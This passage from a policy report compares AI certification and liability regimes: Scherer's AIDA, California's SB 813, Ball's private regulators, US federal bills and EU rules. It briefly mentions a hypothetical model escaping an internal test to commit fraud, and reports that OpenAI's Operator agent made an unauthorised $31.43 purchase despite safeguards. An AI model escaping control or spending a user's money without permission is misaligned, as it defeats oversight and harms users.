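Montgomery objected that existing agencies could already regulate AI in their own fields and that creating a new one might delay action. Senator Chris Coons replied that those agencies lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars. Senator Mazie Hirono raised a harder problem for IBM's approach. The same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so rules for particular uses may not cover the model itself.

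By 2026 the politics favoured existing institutions over a new agency. In a framework published that spring, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, as Zweifel-Keegan noted. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the Energy Department, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft uses Commerce. Using an existing department saves the time needed to set up an agency, but neither department would have the general authority over AI that Scherer wanted for his agency.

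Senator Dick Durbin raised another concern, that an American agency would have no power over AI developed abroad. A rule about release can partly solve this by covering anyone who sells AI in the country, wherever it was built, as the EU AI Act does in the EU.

### How the EU checks a high-risk system

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts most of its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the developer or the company that sells the system under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market.

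The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under EU product law, as many medical devices do. A system is also high-risk if its use is on the Act's own list, which includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but the provider must record its reasons. This exception does not cover systems that profile people.

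Hiring is on the list, so the provider of a program that ranks job applicants must manage the program's risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs and enable a person to oversee the results. The provider must also compile a technical file that describes the program's purpose, design, data, testing and known limits.

The provider then carries out the assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control, so no outsider has to examine the program before it goes on sale. The provider checks that its quality-management system, the technical file and the way it developed the program all meet the Act's requirements. It signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and adds the CE mark, the symbol found on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe. It must also register the program in an EU database and keep the technical file for ten years.

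EU law on medical devices ordinarily requires a program that looks for tumours in medical scans to be checked by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has approved to assess products. The body examines the AI requirements in the same procedure. It audits the provider's quality system, reviews the technical file and can see the training and test data. It can ask for more evidence or run its own tests, and can examine the trained model if other methods are not enough. If the program passes, the body issues a certificate, and the provider can then sign the declaration and add the CE mark.

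A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the maximum is lower for small companies. National authorities can also order it to withdraw the system. Separate liability laws determine whether victims can claim compensation.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance do not require a new assessment. A hospital or distributor that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

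### General-purpose models and the timetable

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers do not need a conformity assessment or permission to release these models, but they must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Developers must notify the European Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation and order a model off the market. It supervises models after release and can impose fines, but it cannot veto a release in advance.

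These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's list, including the hiring program, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The tumour program still needs a notified body because medical-device law already requires one.

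### Compared with AIDA

AIDA would involve the government more in testing than the EU does, because the Agency would see a system's source code and run its own tests. The EU's procedure is compulsory, but companies do much of the checking themselves. The provider of the hiring program shows its file to the authorities only if they ask, and they can demand source code only when other evidence is insufficient.

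| | AIDA | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | EU: hiring program | EU: tumour program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, then the Agency | The Energy Department | The provider | The provider, with a review by a notified body |
| What outsiders see before release | Full source code and test results | Code, data and weights on request | A database entry | The technical file and data, and the model if necessary |
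| After a major change | A short procedure for new versions | Whoever makes the change must join the programme | The provider repeats its own assessment | The notified body assesses it again |
| Release without the procedure | Legal, with strict liability | At least $1 million a day | A fine or withdrawal | A fine or withdrawal |

The two systems also deal with modifications at different times. Under the EU rules, a distributor that alters the tumour program must have it assessed again before selling it. AIDA would let the distributor sell the altered version, and a judge would decide only after an injury whether it still matched the certificate. The EU approach can prevent the injury if the distributor recognises the change as substantial or an authority notices it. AIDA would give the distributor a financial reason to be careful even when no authority is monitoring it.

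## Certification tied to liability: safe-harbour bills and EU product liability

Under most licensing plans, a company needs approval to release a system, but anyone the system injures must prove the same things in court whether or not the company got it. Under Scherer's AIDA, what the victim has to prove would depend on whether the system was certified. In 2025 a California bill and a paper by the policy researcher Dean Ball each proposed a version of this idea, offering developers a safe harbour (legal protection for firms that meet stated conditions) if they passed a private body's checks. Neither would have raised the liability of firms that didn't take part, as AIDA would have.

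### California's SB 813

State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, began as a plan for the state to approve private certifiers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes the version of March 26, 2025. The attorney general would designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing developers, dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and deciding which updates needed a new certificate. The attorney general would assess the plan, the staff's qualifications and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, but could not alter the plan.

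The certifier would check whether a developer had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practice for preventing injury and property damage. AIDA would put a federal agency in charge of standards and testing, while the California bill would have left both to the certifiers.

In return, the developer would get a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct, provided the product was certified when the injury happened. The committee thought this would also protect companies using the product. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer, whereas AIDA would have let them sue both for negligence.

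At the committee's hearing in April, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The presumption would protect only developers, and a plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill in this form. The presumption would probably have changed little, because plaintiffs suing for negligence in California already have to prove a lack of care.

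The solvent firm from the earlier example shows how much the protection shrank. Under ordinary negligence law, the firm would expect to pay $150,000 a year. The original defence would have cut that almost to zero. If the presumption lowered the victims' success rate from 30% to 25%, it would have saved the firm only $25,000 a year.

AIDA's certificate would save the same firm more, but only because AIDA would first raise the liability of uncertified firms. Certified firms would still be liable for negligence, as they are now. AIDA would therefore reward certification by placing a burden on firms that stay out, whereas SB 813 would have rewarded it at the expense of certified firms' victims.

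By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability rule among its provisions, and a new state commission had taken over the attorney general's role. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill and complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) examined a later version in July, under which the commission would publish a minimum standard for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety.

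The governor signed a much reduced version of the bill on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) also omits the commission. The state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating expert auditors, now called independent verification organisations. They may charge the companies they assess, but their fee cannot depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, and the state does not endorse any AI system.

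If someone sues over harm from AI, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, so this clause may add little to existing law. Under the law, failing to meet a standard also does not by itself make a company liable.

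The enacted text cites no academic work. The Judiciary Committee's discussion of liability quotes a 2024 article about European law and does not mention Scherer.

### Ball's private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a narrower shield from liability, covering only harm caused by people who misuse a developer's models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it, though the paper gives only his own views. He doesn't cite Scherer, and names *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, as one of his largest sources of inspiration.

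A government commission, ideally federal, would license several private regulators. A developer could choose one, meet its technical standards for safety and security, and submit to a yearly audit. If a criminal then used the developer's model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The pensioner could still sue the developer if the model instead escaped from an internal test and committed the fraud itself. A developer that did not join the scheme would remain under existing law.

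Ball compared AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. A person who is cheated over the phone cannot sue the phone company. He thought intelligence had so many possible uses that no firm could pay for every misuse of it. He also expected plaintiffs to sue the richest company rather than the one most to blame. His example was Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up had built partly on a model from Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone in the United States, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue.

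The comparison with phone companies is imperfect because AI developers, unlike phone companies, can train their products to refuse dangerous requests. Ball himself lists resistance to manipulation and monitoring for illicit use among the tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility. He wanted private regulators, rather than juries, to decide how much of this was enough.

He also offered weaker versions, in which the shield could apply only to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, a firm could get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This would preserve lawsuits for the largest disasters, although a firm with $20 million still could not pay for them.

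### Two federal bills

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2025, would give developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. A developer would have to publish a technical description of its product and the main instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professional users about known limitations and failures. Nobody would have to test or certify the product.

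The developer would then be immune from liability for errors the product made when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The developer would have thirty days to update its documents after releasing a new version or finding a serious new fault, and would lose protection if missing that deadline caused the harm. A developer that published nothing would stay under existing law.

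In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025), Lummis said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. But a patient can ordinarily win damages from a doctor only by showing that the doctor was careless. If the doctor had good reason to trust the program, the patient could be unable to win damages from anyone. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

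U.S. courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, which puts it outside product liability law (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make it easier to sue by treating AI systems as products. The bill would let victims sue in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect.

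Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would be strictly liable for a defect, even if it had taken every possible care. But to prove that a design was defective, the victim would usually have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable, safer alternative. Scherer's strict liability for uncertified AI has no such requirement. However, the Act would apply to every developer, so a company could not escape strict liability by getting a certificate.

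Under the bill, a court would have to treat a product that broke a safety law or regulation as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complied, the court could consider that but still find a defect. A company using the AI could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026.

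The Obernolte–Trahan draft also kept certification separate from liability. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists no immunity for developers that passed their audits, and the draft would not override common-law claims. In October Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

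### Product liability in the EU

In the EU, passing a conformity assessment does not protect a company from a product liability claim. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still applies to older products. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

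An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the relevant safety requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

The court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it violated a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to hand over evidence the court has ordered it to disclose. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

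Following the rules helps the manufacturer much less. A certificate may be evidence that the product was safe, but the court can still find a defect. A manufacturer has a defence if its product was defective because it complied with a legal requirement, but only if the law itself demanded the dangerous feature. Another defence, which member states may restrict, applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter for AI systems whose behaviour surprises even experts.

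The directive entitles people to compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover discrimination alone, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program would have to rely on discrimination law or other national rules.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mainly on national law.

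### One missed tumour under three systems

Suppose a hospital uses the tumour-detection program from the earlier example. The updated program passes every check that applies to it but then misses a tumour. The doctor relies on the result, and the delay costs the patient $1 million. Under all three systems, the patient has to link the program's mistake to her loss, which may be difficult because she already had cancer.

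Under AIDA, she would have to prove that the developer, the hospital or someone else involved had been careless. If the developer had released the update without certifying it, she could collect the whole $1 million from the hospital without proving carelessness.

Under the first version of SB 813, the certificate would have defeated her claim and left her to bear the loss. Under the enacted law, she can still sue for negligence, and the court can consider the program's audit. Ball's shield would make no difference, because nobody misused the program.

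In the EU, she could sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness. She would need to prove a defect, but the court could order the manufacturer to disclose its test results. If the update had broken a medical-device rule meant to prevent missed diagnoses, the court would presume the defect. The AI Act's rules for medical devices could not support that presumption until they start to apply in August 2028. The manufacturer would remain responsible for an update under its control. The hospital's liability would depend on national law unless the hospital had substantially modified the program.

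| | What she must prove besides harm and causation | Effect of passing the check | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA, certified | Carelessness | Rules out strict liability | Whoever was careless, or the Agency's fund if all the private parties are insolvent |
| AIDA, uncertified | Nothing more | None, because there is no certificate | The developer, distributor or hospital |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Intentional misconduct | Defeats any other claim | Usually nobody |
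| SB 813, enacted | Carelessness, in a negligence claim | Evidence for the court to consider | Whoever was careless |
| EU product liability | A defect, which the court may presume | Possible evidence, but no defence | The manufacturer |

If the EU manufacturer were insolvent, the patient might get nothing. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to.

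### When the certifier is wrong

A shield against negligence claims matters most when the certifier has made a mistake. A developer that has taken heightened care should win a negligence case anyway, though the shield spares it the cost of a trial and the risk that a jury gets the facts wrong, which was a large part of Ball's argument. But the shield also protects a careless developer whose faults the certifier missed, leaving the victim to bear the loss.

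Private certifiers also have a reason to be lenient. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a race to the bottom, in which certifiers compete for clients by lowering their standards. The original SB 813 would have let certifiers audit their own independence. A coalition of advocacy groups that opposed the bill said the attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier, even if no applicant was good enough.

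Under Ball's proposal, the government could revoke the licence of a private regulator that ignored violations, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection from liability. Ball argued that this would give developers a reason to avoid lax regulators, because they could lose their own immunity after an accident by a competitor certified by the same regulator.

However, the government might be reluctant to revoke a private regulator's licence. If that regulator covered most of the leading laboratories, revocation would expose the careful ones to liability along with the careless one. A later revocation would not have revived the first victims' claims either, because SB 813's original defence depended on whether the product was certified at the time of the injury.

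The committee also expected the shield to discourage care after certification. A company using a certified product would have a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about them might help a plaintiff show that it had acted intentionally. AIDA handles this problem better because a hospital or distributor that ignored a known fault could still lose a negligence case.

Supporters replied that waiting for lawsuits is a poor way to set safety standards. The Reason Foundation, in *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, argued that certification would reward companies for acting early and give them more predictable rules, but warned against letting private certifiers acquire coercive powers. Ball thought that letting developers choose between certification and ordinary liability would show which worked better. But their choices would show only which system suited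 developers, because the pedestrian or patient who might get hurt has no say in whether a company joins.

A no-fault compensation fund could remove some of this conflict, because victims would not have to prove that anyone was to blame. Haykel, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants policymakers to consider combining such funds (the "net") with lawsuits (the "stick") and immunity (the "carrot"). He describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases. A court might decide that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, which would leave the reporter uncompensated. AIDA's fund would not help with a similar but larger loss, because it pays only people who have already won a negligence case.

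Funds can also be cheaper to run. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. At those rates, getting $500,000 to victims costs about $1 million through the courts but less than $600,000 through a fund. Developers could therefore pay less than under strict liability while victims received just as much.

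A fund does little to encourage safety if every developer pays the same amount. Contributions would have to rise with each system's risk, which someone would still need to assess. But a fund could charge uncertified developers more, which would preserve AIDA's reward for certification without making it harder for victims to get compensation.
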